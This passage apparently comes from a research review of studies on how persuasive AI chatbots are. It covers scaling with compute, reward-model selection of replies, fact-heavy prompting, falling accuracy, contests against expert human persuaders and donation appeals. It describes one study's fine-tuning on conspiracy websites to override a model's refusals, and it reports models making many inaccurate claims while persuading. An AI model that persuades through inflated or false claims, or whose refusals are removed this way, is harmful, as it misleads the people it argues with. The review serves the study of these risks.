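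The commercial models could also make the line through all models look straighter than it would if only size varied. The most persuasive models at the right-hand end of the graph are GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o, which OpenAI may have post-trained better than the researchers' simple procedure would have. The study has no chat-tuned models above about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, so it can't separate the effect of compute from that of post-training at that level.

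### How much conversation adds

Some participants in the first and third experiments read a persuasive message of about 200 words instead of chatting. A message from GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved people by 2.94 points more (interval 1.45 to 4.43). A message from GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation moved people by 3.60 more (2.55 to 4.65). Hackenburg and colleagues give these gains as 41 and 52 percent. The second percentage matches their figures, but 2.94 is 48 percent of 6.1, so the gains in points are safer to quote.

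The strategies explain very little of the three-point gain, if any. The models that wrote messages had only a plain instruction to be persuasive, while those in conversations were given one of eight strategies, some better than the plain instruction and some worse. Averaged over all models in each experiment, the mix of strategies did about 0.3 points better than the plain instruction in the first experiment and 0.1 points worse in the third.

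Time probably explains more. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, while a 200-word text takes about one minute to read. The comparison therefore measures what a campaign would gain by offering a chatbot instead of a leaflet if people would talk to it for that long. It doesn't show that a conversation persuades more than nine minutes of reading.

In the United States, by contrast, Argyle and colleagues found that interactive exchanges were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that studies with this result have been smaller, which could explain it. Even with 1,503 people reading the static message in the first experiment, the interval for the gain was three points wide, so a much smaller study could easily miss a real difference. Argyle's team also designed their exchanges to make participants think harder about the issue, while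 most of the *Levers* conversations used other means of persuasion. Hölbling and colleagues also think conversation may have an advantage, but in the studies they pooled, the newer models were often the ones that held conversations, so the advantage could partly reflect the models.

### Is the slope steeper in conversation?

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasiveness could increase more with model size in conversation than in single messages. Their estimates of 1.8 points per tenfold increase in size for conversation and 2.9 for single messages don't necessarily contradict this. The *Levers* study measured size in compute and the single-message study measured it in parameters, so the slopes need converting before they can be compared.

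Compute grows with both parameters and training tokens. A model with ten times the parameters takes ten times the compute if the amount of text stays the same, and a hundred times (two steps on the logarithmic scale) if the text also grows tenfold. The following table is calculated from the published slopes and is not a result from either study.

| Training tokens when parameters grow tenfold | Growth in compute | Gain by the chat-tuned line | Gain by the line for all models |
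|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 times | 1.8 points | 1.6 points |
| 1.8 times as many | 18 times | 2.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 10 times as many | 100 times | 3.7 points | 3.2 points |

If training tokens grow in proportion to parameters, the conversation slope of 3.2 to 3.7 points is close to the 2.9 that Hackenburg and colleagues found for single messages. If tokens stay fixed, the conversation slope is clearly lower. The middle row uses the average relation between tokens and parameters among the ten chat-tuned models in the first experiment, whose training text grew much more slowly than their size. For example, Qwen1.5-32B has 64 times the parameters of Qwen1.5-0.5B but less than twice the training tokens.

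Plotting the persuasiveness of those ten models directly against their parameter counts also avoids the conversion. A straight line fitted this way rises by about 2.8 points per tenfold increase in parameters, almost the same as for single messages. That slope is probably a little high, because the fit weights every model equally, and the same method gives 2.2 points per tenfold increase in compute, compared with 1.8 from the researchers' more careful fit. A reasonable range for conversation is therefore 2.3 to 2.8 points per tenfold increase in parameters. The single-message interval, 1.5 to 4.3, contains that whole range, so the data don't show a difference between the two slopes.

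The studies also differ in country, issues, post-training data and models tested, any of which could change how much persuasiveness rises with size. With those cautions, there is no sign yet that size matters more in conversation. Conversation seems to add about three points for models near the frontier, while the gain from size stays roughly the same.

It is unclear whether parameter count or training compute better predicts persuasiveness. Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5-32B used almost the same compute, but the Qwen model, with four times the parameters, was 2.1 points more persuasive. Llama 3 8B also did no better than Qwen1.5-7B, despite training on nearly four times as much text. Both comparisons suggest that parameter count is the better predictor, as did the single-message study. But Llama 3 70B beat the slightly larger Qwen1.5-72B by 1.7 points after training on five times as much text. This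 matters a good deal for forecasts because a developer can raise compute a hundredfold without making the model much larger.

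## What makes one model more persuasive than another of the same size?

The two versions of GPT-4o probably had the same pre-training, yet the newer one shifted people's views about three points further. Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't see what OpenAI had changed, but they made their own changes and measured the effect of each. They trained models to persuade, had a second model choose among draft replies, and gave the persuader different instructions. The best of these changes increased persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in compute would, while others had no effect or made the models less persuasive.

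### Choosing the best of several replies

The most effective method left the persuading model unchanged and used a second model, called a reward model, to choose among its replies. The researchers trained the reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a participant's opinion would change, given the conversation so far. In new conversations, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

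| Model | Effect without selection | Effect with selection | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.93 | 8.97 | +3.04 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.64 | 9.76 | +2.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 (second experiment) | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4.5 (second experiment) | 11.44 | 11.50 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 (third experiment) | 8.62 | 8.89 | +0.27 |
| Grok-3 | 9.05 | 9.66 | +0.61 |
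| GPT-4.5 (third experiment) | 10.51 | 11.78 | +1.27 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.76 | 12.74 | +0.98 |

Selection increased the persuasive effect of the two open models by an average of 2.32 points (interval 1.89 to 2.75), from a starting effect of 7.3. The smaller model gained more and matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Its effect rose from 5.93 to 8.97 points, a 51 percent increase that the study's summary reports as the largest gain from post-training. Based on the trend for chat-tuned models, a gain of that size would take about 45 times the compute without selection.

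Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build very persuasive systems this way. However, the 8-billion-parameter model only wrote the drafts, and the reward model that chose among them was a version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. The experiments don't show whether a small reward model would choose as well, and anyone copying the method would also need tens of thousands of conversations with measured changes in opinion.

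Selection helped the developer post-trained models much less, adding an average of 0.63 points (0.21 to 1.05) to their 9.8-point effect. It made no difference in the second experiment (−0.08) but added 0.80 points in the third. The third experiment had more than four times as many participants talking to these models and used 20 drafts per turn instead of 12. The researchers suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which would leave less to gain from choosing the best draft.

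The gains might be larger if the reward model could also choose the rhetorical strategy. In each conversation, the persuader followed one strategy, and the reward model could only pick among drafts written under it, even if that strategy was weak.

### Training on successful conversations

The researchers also fine-tuned the two open models, which means they trained them further, in this case to imitate 9,270 conversations chosen for being highly persuasive. This added only 0.26 points, which chance could explain (−0.17 to 0.69), and combining it with selection worked no better than selection alone.

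One plausible reason is that a successful conversation doesn't always reflect good persuasion. A participant might move 30 points because the model argued well, or because she had hardly thought about the issue before, and training a model to imitate the conversation doesn't distinguish between the two. The reward model learned from six times as many conversations, with a range of outcomes, so it could learn how better replies differed from worse ones.

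A smaller, more recent experiment did find a gain from fine-tuning. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) began with a version of Llama 3.1 8B altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write persuasively, so they first trained it on conspiracy websites, which overrode the remaining refusals. They then trained it on the arguments Anthropic had collected for its 2024 study. Finally, they used preference optimization, showing the model pairs of arguments for the same claim and training it to favour the one that had persuaded Anthropic's readers more.

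In the experiment, 835 Americans on Prolific were randomly assigned to five groups. Three groups each read texts the model wrote after a different stage, one read texts by GPT-4, and the control group read neutral texts. Every participant read about ten issues, such as statehood for Washington, DC and whether to keep the penny, and rated their agreement before and after each text. All the models tailored their texts to the reader's age, education, politics, values and other details.

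Agreement rose by 0.056 on the study's scale in the control group, 0.103 after the conspiracy stage, 0.178 after training on arguments and 0.185 after preference optimization. Training on arguments raised agreement by 0.30 standard deviations more than the conspiracy stage did, and preference optimization added a further 0.03, which was not significant. The benefit of training on arguments was largest among people who agreed least at the start and almost disappeared among those who already agreed.

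This result probably doesn't contradict the null result in the *Levers* experiments. The comparison model had just learned to write like a conspiracy blog, so some of the gain may come from learning to argue for a claim, which the *Levers* models could already do. The lack of gain from preference optimization is also weak evidence that the method doesn't help. With about 175 people per group, the true difference could be as large as 0.2 standard deviations, and Dalmiere and colleagues point out that the preference pairs came from the same collection of arguments as the previous stage.

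Surprisingly, GPT-4's texts did no better than the neutral ones (0.055 against 0.056). In the *Levers* experiments, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved readers by six points, and the single-message study also found clear effects for models of that generation. Something in the texts or the setting may have made GPT-4 less persuasive. If so, the other groups' results may not carry over to other settings either. The researchers didn't preregister the study, and the data violated some assumptions of their planned analysis.

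### What instructions change

In every persuasive conversation in the *Levers* experiments, the model followed one of eight instructions, chosen at random. The basic instruction told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. The table shows each instruction's effect compared with the basic one, averaged over all the experiments, and the average number of fact-checkable claims the models made per conversation in the third experiment.

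| Instruction | Difference from basic, points | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Information: give many facts and much evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Any mix of the other strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate: use techniques from parliamentary debates | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms: show that other people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Basic | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling: use personal experiences and narrative | −0.02 | 6.9 |
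| Moral reframing: appeal to the listener's moral values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing: draw out the listener's views before arguing | −1.53 | 2.4 |

The 27 percent gain from prompting reported in the study's summary comes from the information instruction. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than no strategy. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean they are poor strategies for people to use. Human canvassers developed deep canvassing for face-to-face conversations, and people may find an AI less empathetic. Starting by listening also leaves little time to argue in a nine-minute chat.

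A later test did not reproduce the advantage of the information instruction. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues gave it word for word to four newer models in conversations with Americans about immigration and the minimum wage. They measured the share of people who supported a policy, so their points are not comparable with points on the attitude scale. The models shifted that share by 19.6 points on immigration and 13.9 on the minimum wage with the information instruction, and by 21.0 and 13.3 with a plain instruction to persuade.

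A 27 percent gain would have been about 6 points on immigration and 4 on the minimum wage, so noise alone is unlikely to have hidden it. The instruction's effect also differed between models. GPT-4.1's persuasive effect fell from 17.1 points to 12.7 when it was told to use information, whereas those of Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 each rose by less than two. From this and a second experiment, Chen's team conclude that the instruction helps Claude and Grok and hurts GPT models. It is unclear why it hurts them, because OpenAI's most persuasive models gained the most from it in the *Levers* experiments. The Yale result covers only two issues, so it can't overturn one based on hundreds, but it does show that no single instruction is best for every model.

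### Counting the facts

The table of instructions suggests that models persuade by supplying facts. *Levers* tested this by measuring claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. GPT-4o extracted the claims from every message, 466,769 in total, and a version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Two professional fact-checkers did the same for 198 messages. Their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87 and their accuracy scores at 0.84. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so this check does not cover the other models' writing.

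For each instruction in each set of conversations, the researchers compared the average number of claims with the participants' average final opinion. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). The correlation was 0.77, but its interval was wide (0.09 to 0.99).

They also estimated how much of the variation in persuasion could be explained by claim density. They predicted the average number of claims for every combination of model, training, instruction and personal data, then compared how well those numbers predicted people's final opinions with the best prediction that the same combinations allowed. Claim density accounted for 44 percent of the explainable variation, and for 75 percent among developer post-trained models. Beckwith's *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots*, the announcement from the publisher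 of *Science*, rounds the 44 percent to roughly half of the variance in persuasion effects. These figures describe differences between versions of the persuader. Most of the difference between participants' final ratings comes from what they already thought.

The researchers randomly assigned the model, the instruction and the use of selection, so those factors caused the differences in persuasion between the groups. They did not randomly assign the number of claims. An instruction to use facts also changes a model's tone, the length of its replies and how many questions it asks, and any of these could account for part of the effect. The 0.30 points are the change that tends to occur when an instruction leads a model to make one more claim. Adding a claim and changing nothing else may have a different effect. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues later intervened more directly by slowing an AI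 to human writing speed.

Several results in the study can't be explained by the number of claims alone. With the reward model, the open models made only 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that accounts for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points they gained. In the third experiment, the information instruction produced 17 more claims than the basic one, which should have added about five points but added 2.8. Telling the model to show that other people agree nearly tripled the number of claims in that experiment but made the model slightly less persuasive than the basic instruction did.

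The commercial models in the third experiment are another exception. The table separates conversations under the information instruction from those under the other seven instructions. A claim counts as accurate if it scored above 50.

| Model | Persuasive effect, all instructions | Claims: other / information | Accurate claims: other / information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.62 | 3 / 11 | 90% / 84% |
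| GPT-4.5 | 10.51 | 8 / 22 | 82% / 72% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.76 | 9 / 28 | 78% / 62% |
| Grok-3 | 9.05 | 13 / 35 | 73% / 45% |

Grok-3 made the most claims but was less persuasive than two of the other models, so what a claim is about and how well it responds to the reader must matter too.

Participants' ratings of how informative they found the conversation tracked persuasion more closely than the claim count did, with a correlation of 0.90 across instructions. The ratings also fit the reward model's effect somewhat better. Selection by the reward model raised the average rating by 3.3 points out of 100, which would correspond to about 1.3 points of persuasion. But the rating may partly be a result of persuasion, since people who have just changed their minds may call a conversation informative for that reason.

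### Why accuracy fell

On average, 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate. The methods that made models more persuasive mostly lowered that share. Selection by the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. The newer GPT-4o was 12.5 points less accurate than the older one. The information instruction lowered accuracy for all four models in the third experiment. Based on the averages in the table, the newer GPT-4o made about ten inaccurate claims per conversation under the information instruction and about two under the other instructions.

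Greater persuasion comes with lower accuracy when a method makes a model produce many more facts, perhaps because the model runs out of facts it knows well. But among chat-tuned models, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Fine-tuning on successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points without changing persuasion.

Accuracy scores are safer to compare within one experiment than between experiments. GPT-4o's August 2024 version scored 82 percent under the other instructions in the second experiment and 90 percent in the third, although the model hadn't changed. GPT-4.5's score likewise rose by 12 points. The finding that GPT-4.5 was wrong more than 30 percent of the time comes from the second experiment, and its error rate was lower in the third.

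False claims could have caused the extra persuasion, since an invented statistic can suit an argument better than a real one, or they could be a by-product of making so many claims. The researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information and compared it with the same model under the normal information instruction. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, and persuasion fell by 0.73 points, a drop that chance could explain. This favours the by-product explanation, but only weakly, because the instruction hardly changed how much the model fabricated.

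The researchers then compared all the randomized conditions and found that, for a given total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. This comparison is correlational, but it covers much larger differences in accuracy. The results for the four commercial models are consistent with it, since their accuracy falls steadily as the number of claims rises, while their persuasiveness doesn't follow the same order. If false claims are a by-product, a model trained to check its facts could be just as persuasive, but none of these experiments tested one.

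### Combining everything that works

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive a model would be if someone used the best options together. They trained a statistical model on part of the data to predict opinion change from the persuading model, instruction, training and use of personal data. They then applied it to conversations it hadn't seen, took the 500 with the highest predictions, and measured how much those participants' opinions had changed. Picking the combination with the highest score would have overstated the effect, because the top score among hundreds of small groups is usually due partly to luck.

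The effect in those 500 conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among participants who had initially disagreed with the stance, it was 26.1 points, compared with an average of 15.2. The preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues gives 26.5 for this group. Both versions report a 74.3 percent increase, which matches 26.5, so the 26.1 in the accepted manuscript may be an error. The persuaders made 22.5 claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6, and 30 percent of their claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 percent.

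Most of the gain seems to come from using a strong model and asking it for facts. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5 with the information instruction reached 14.7 points (12.4 to 17.1), although with few participants. The 15.9 points are not an upper limit, even for models of that period, because the researchers could only combine the options they had tested.

These participants were paid, and they chose to stay in the conversation for several minutes. The researchers think perhaps the most important limit on persuasion outside a survey is that few people will volunteer for a long, fact-heavy argument about politics with a chatbot.

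## How persuasive are the models of 2025 and 2026?

The trends above come from models released by spring 2025, so newer models can be used to test them. If persuasiveness rises by 1.6 to 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in compute, the next generation should be perhaps a point or two more persuasive. A gain of five or ten points would mean that the trend no longer held.

The largest test of newer models is *AI out-persuades expert humans*, a set of four preregistered experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026. The experiments tested Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 from Anthropic, ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google and Grok 4.20 from xAI. The analysis covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants.

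### Against debaters and canvassers

Three of the four experiments measured attitudes to ten British policy stances, such as keeping the monarchy, abolishing the two-child benefit cap and raising the state pension age. Each stance included a drawback, for example that the UK should keep the monarchy even if it costs taxpayers money. Participants rated a stance on the usual 0 to 100 items, and software then matched them with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, in the control group, a non-political chatbot. They were not told whether their partner was a person. The median conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes, after which participants rated the stance again. Every AI persuader followed the information instruction from the *Levers* experiments.

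The human persuaders came from four groups. The random laypeople were Prolific workers. The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 workers in a three-week persuasion tournament. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which stances to argue, and all the other persuaders had to argue the same ones. The professional canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performers in every group except the random laypeople won prizes of up to £1,000.

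| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Seven days' notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | About 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | The same research, then 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

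The AI moved people by 13.9 points in the two experiments with laypeople and debaters. Most of the leads in the table come from an analysis that also includes the canvasser experiment, and they imply that the AI moved people by about 12.9 points.

Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how much each of their conversations had changed the participant's view. They could also look up what the AI would have written at any point in their old transcripts. Afterwards they wrote 19 percent more words per message, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which chance could explain (interval −0.5 to 2.5).

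Group averages could hide a few people who matched the AI, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each persuader in the lay and debater groups. The best, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points. The estimation method pulls noisy individual scores towards the group's average, which would hide a true outlier. Without this adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's. If everyone had been exactly as persuasive as the AI, about 16 estimates would have been significantly above it by chance.

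The AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who were initially more opposed (8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement, 3.7 at the 75th), perhaps because people who already agree have less room to move. Among those initially opposed, 24 to 34 percent came to agree after talking to a human, depending on the group, compared with 48 percent after talking to the AI.

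Some features of the design worked against the human persuaders. They could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, so even debaters with notes had to write every message on the spot. They were also strangers to the participants and could communicate only by text. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people might do better by voice or face to face, but add that large experiments have found only a small benefit from video over text, and none from skilled listening over video.

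People quitting the experiments is a smaller concern. Between 4 and 5 percent of the matched participants in the attitude experiments gave no final rating. In the lay and debater experiments, fewer people quit in the AI and control groups. The AI still led under worst-case assumptions about who quit.

An earlier comparison suggests that an AI does not always beat people who have a financial reason to persuade. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 with paid human persuaders, all trying to steer people taking a quiz towards a particular answer. Whether the AI did better depended on the model and on whether the persuader was being truthful or deceptive. Its advantage also shrank over repeated interactions. Hackenburg's team used the same pay scheme for their random laypeople,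 but the two studies measure different things, since a quiz question has a correct answer and someone unsure of it has good reason to defer to a confident partner. The shrinking advantage is harder to set aside. Participants in the expert study could take part several times, but on a different issue each time, and the analysis adjusts for how many conversations they had already had. The expert study therefore doesn't show what happens when one person argues with the same AI every day.

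### The throughput test

Throughput is the rate at which a persuader produces text. The elite debaters wrote 54 words per reply on average and took about 95 seconds. The AI wrote 294 words and started answering in under a second. Over a whole conversation, the AI wrote roughly 1,900 words and a coached debater wrote roughly 300.

To find out whether this explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues added a group of participants who talked to a constrained AI. It had the same instruction to use facts, but the software delayed each reply by about 92 seconds and the researchers held its length to an average of 51 words. Length was the harder part, because models follow a word limit only loosely, some running over it and others under. The researchers therefore changed the limit every day with this formula:

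new target = (debaters' average − share of sample collected × model's average so far) ÷ (1 − share of sample collected)

If the debaters average 51 words and the model has averaged 60 over the first 40 percent of the sample, the new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words. If the model averages 45 for the rest of the experiment, its overall average is 51.

The constrained AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6), whereas the unconstrained AI was 4.1 points more persuasive than the debaters. The unconstrained AI was also 4.2 points more persuasive than the constrained one (2.8 to 5.5). People were randomly assigned to one version or the other, so the limits on length and speed must have caused that drop. Conversations with the constrained AI had almost as many turns as those with the unconstrained one (6.4 and 6.5), so shorter conversations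 can't explain it.

Two other measurements indicate that the constraint mattered because it reduced the information people received. The AI's fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they learned from it each fell by about 11.8 points out of 100. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the chat and how well the partner understood them fell by about half as much, and they found the constrained AI more human.

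Across all human and AI groups in the lay and debater experiments, the logarithm of the number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in average persuasive effect. When the researchers adjusted for it, the difference between human and AI persuaders was no longer significant.

This is stronger evidence for the role of information than the *Levers* experiments offered, because the researchers changed how much the AI could write without changing its instructions. But the constraint made replies both shorter and slower. Without a group that received short replies immediately, or long replies after a delay, the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

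The claim counts also don't fit perfectly. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims, or 54 percent, which implies about 4.6 claims per conversation afterwards. The constrained AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. If the AI lost 4.2 points when its claims fell from 37 to 12, the same logarithmic relation would predict a further loss of about 3.6 points at 4.6 claims. The debaters therefore seem to have been more persuasive per claim than the AI, perhaps because they chose their claims better or fitted them more closely to what the participant had said.

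The AI's lead probably comes mainly from volume. At human speed and length, these models argued about as well as champion debaters who had practised against them. They won by delivering six times as many words in the same conversation. That advantage should shrink wherever people won't read 300-word replies. It also doesn't obviously grow with model size, since a small model can write long replies quickly too, though probably with fewer accurate facts. Some of the six models made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

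### Asking for real money

The fourth experiment tested whether a conversation could persuade people to donate money, since people can change their answer on a survey without giving anything up. Each participant talked with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers or, in the control group, with an AI on a neutral topic, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassing team had experience with the charity, having raised £824,297 for it between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told the AI to explain what a donation achieves in practice, because an earlier study had found that conversations packed with general information were less effective at getting people to act.

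In the current version of the paper, the AI raised donations by 21.3 points over the control group and the canvassers raised them by 6.6, where a point is one penny per participant. The June 2026 version gave 17.2 and 6.4, so early accounts describe the AI as "nearly" three times as effective, while the figure in the current abstract is more than three times. The ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect is so uncertain. Its interval in the June analysis ran from 0.0 to 12.8 points. The gap between the AI and the canvassers, 10.8 points in June (6.4 to 15.1), is a better measure of the advantage.

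In the June analysis, the AI raised the share of people who gave anything by 6.0 points and the average gift among those who gave by 12.9. Participants also rated it higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about, including six it had not been told to use, such as helping people plan how they would give. Those ratings may partly reflect a halo effect, since people who have just decided to donate may think well of whoever asked them. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller commitment than a monthly direct debit, but the result shows that the AI's advantage extends beyond survey answers.

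### Do newer models persuade more?

AI beat champion debaters in the expert study, while models and people were about equally persuasive in some earlier studies. Much of this change may come from the format and the instruction rather than from newer models. Many of the earlier studies used short messages, where an AI can't use its speed. The expert study gave every model a long conversation and the instruction that had worked best. One of its six models, ChatGPT-4o, belongs to the generation tested in 2025.

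Comparing the six models with each other would be a better test of progress, but the main text of Hackenburg and colleagues' paper gives the effect on attitudes only as an average over all of them. The paper describes Claude Opus 4.6 as consistently the best. Clark (2026), summarizing the study in his newsletter, *Import AI 462*, names Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6 as the strongest persuaders, followed by a group containing ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes both Opus models, though his account of Opus 4.6 matches the researchers' own. So Opus 4.6 beat ChatGPT-4o, but neither account gives the margin. Neither puts GPT-5.4 ahead of ChatGPT-4o, although GPT-5.4 is much more capable in general.

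Most conversations with laypeople and debaters took place around November 2025, and the canvasser experiment followed in about April 2026, when more of the newest models were available. If those models were much more persuasive, including the canvasser experiment should raise the AI's average, but the average falls from 13.9 to about 12.9. The researchers found no meaningful differences between the experiments, so the drop isn't evidence that AI became less persuasive, but it doesn't look like rapid growth either.

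The 13.9 points do not clearly show a gain over the 2025 results, although they are two points above the 11.8 that the most persuasive model, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, averaged less than a year earlier. The 11.8 is an average over eight instructions, some of them poor, while every model in the expert study used the best one. In the *Levers* experiments, the information instruction did 2 to 3 points better than the average of all eight. Adding that to 11.8 gives roughly 14 to 15 points for GPT-4o in spring 2025, at least as high as the average for the models of 2025 and 2026. GPT-4.5 with the information instruction had also reached 14.7 points.

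Even the adjusted comparison is rough. The debaters picked the ten stances they expected to argue best, whereas the *Levers* experiments mostly used hundreds of stances that were not chosen that way. The conversations in the expert study were also longer, with a median of 14 minutes compared with an average of nine, which should have favoured the newer models. The control groups differed slightly too, since part of the control group in the first *Levers* experiment read a text instead of chatting. Any of these differences could shift the comparison by a point or two, which is about as much as the trend predicts for a tenfold increase in compute.

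The experiments by Chen and colleagues compare seven models from 2025 with ordinary political advertising. In August 2025, 12,988 Americans took part. Some were in a placebo group, some watched a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds, and others talked to a chatbot that argued for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants or against a $15 minimum wage. The table shows the increase over the placebo group, in percentage points, in the share of people who took the persuader's side.

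| Persuader | Immigration | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| Human campaign video | 13.5 | 5.9 |

The minimum-wage video failed to play, so its figure comes from an earlier study by members of the same team, reweighted to match the new participants. The standard errors for the models are 1.1 to 1.4 points, too large to distinguish models ranked next to each other. A second experiment in November 2025 tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 on 6,157 people. This time the chatbot always argued against the participant's initial view, so the two sets of effects aren't directly comparable. Across both experiments, the Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

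Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their main evidence is that their earlier study, which used Claude 3.5, found no clear difference between the AI and human campaign material, whereas the newer models were clearly more persuasive than the human material. But neither new experiment included an older model, so a change in the chat setup or the participants could also explain the contrast. The ranking of the newer models also fits their conclusion poorly. Grok 4 was less persuasive than Claude Sonnet 4 on both issues, although xAI reported that Grok 4 scored 50.7 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, about twice the score of OpenAI's o3 from a few months earlier.

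Claude models were the most persuasive in both this study and the expert study, although the two covered different countries and issues. Anthropic's models are therefore probably more persuasive than their competitors. As with the two versions of GPT-4o, a developer's post-training choices seem to matter at least as much as a model's release date.

These results favour slow growth or a plateau over faster growth. They can't distinguish slow growth from a plateau, because the gain that the slow trend predicts is no bigger than the differences between the studies. A large acceleration would be easier to see. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AI performance in some areas doubles every eight months. If persuasiveness had grown that fast, it would have risen from 11.8 points in spring 2025 to about 33 a year later, but the expert study found less than half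 that.

### Who measured, and on whom

The studies in this section all measured persuasion on real people. Simulated participants, which are language models playing the part of a person, would be far cheaper, but their stated opinions may not shift as real people's would. The researchers also worked outside the companies that built the models, unlike Anthropic's team, which tested its own models on people in 2024. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took part in both the *Levers* experiments, which covered 19 models, and the expert study. Together these are the closest thing to a government series of persuasion measurements across model generations, although they used different issues and instructions, so their results aren't directly comparable.

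A model's ability to persuade is also separate from whether it complies with requests to persuade. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models would argue for harmful positions, such as those that promote radicalization. The newer GPT and Claude models almost never did so on the most extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, even without prompts designed to bypass its safeguards. On ordinary political topics, the four chatbots in the August 2025 experiment agreed to argue their assigned side in every conversation, including Claude Sonnet 4, the most persuasive of them.

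## Does personal data make a single written message more persuasive?

Researchers debated tailored messages before language models could write them. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) reported in *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* that ads matched to people's personalities changed their behaviour. According to a later article, *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality*, the team predicted Facebook users' personalities, showed them tailored ads and recorded differences in what they bought. More than 3.5 million people took part. The ads targeted extraversion and openness to experience, two of the "Big Five" personality traits.

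In 2018, Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected that the ad platform had chosen who saw each ad, so viewers were not assigned at random. An advertiser picks an audience, but the platform's software decides which of its members see the ad, and it favours those it predicts are more likely to respond. If an ad for extraverts is shown to an extraverted audience and an introverted one, the software may reach the keenest shoppers in one but not the other. Some of the difference in sales could then come from that selection rather than from how well the ad suited its viewers. Having millions of participants doesn't solve this problem, because a larger sample reduces chance differences but not the bias from the software's selection.

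The dispute also mattered for politics, where Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm, had used Facebook data on 50 million voters to target ads in the 2016 US election. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) judge in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* that the firm most likely exaggerated its success.

Tailoring a message means working out what a person is like and then writing something to suit them. Software could already do the first step, but people had to write every version by hand until language models made the writing almost free. Language models also make it easier to answer the 2018 objection, because researchers can now generate a message for each participant during a survey and randomly assign who reads a tailored one.

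### Demographic and political data

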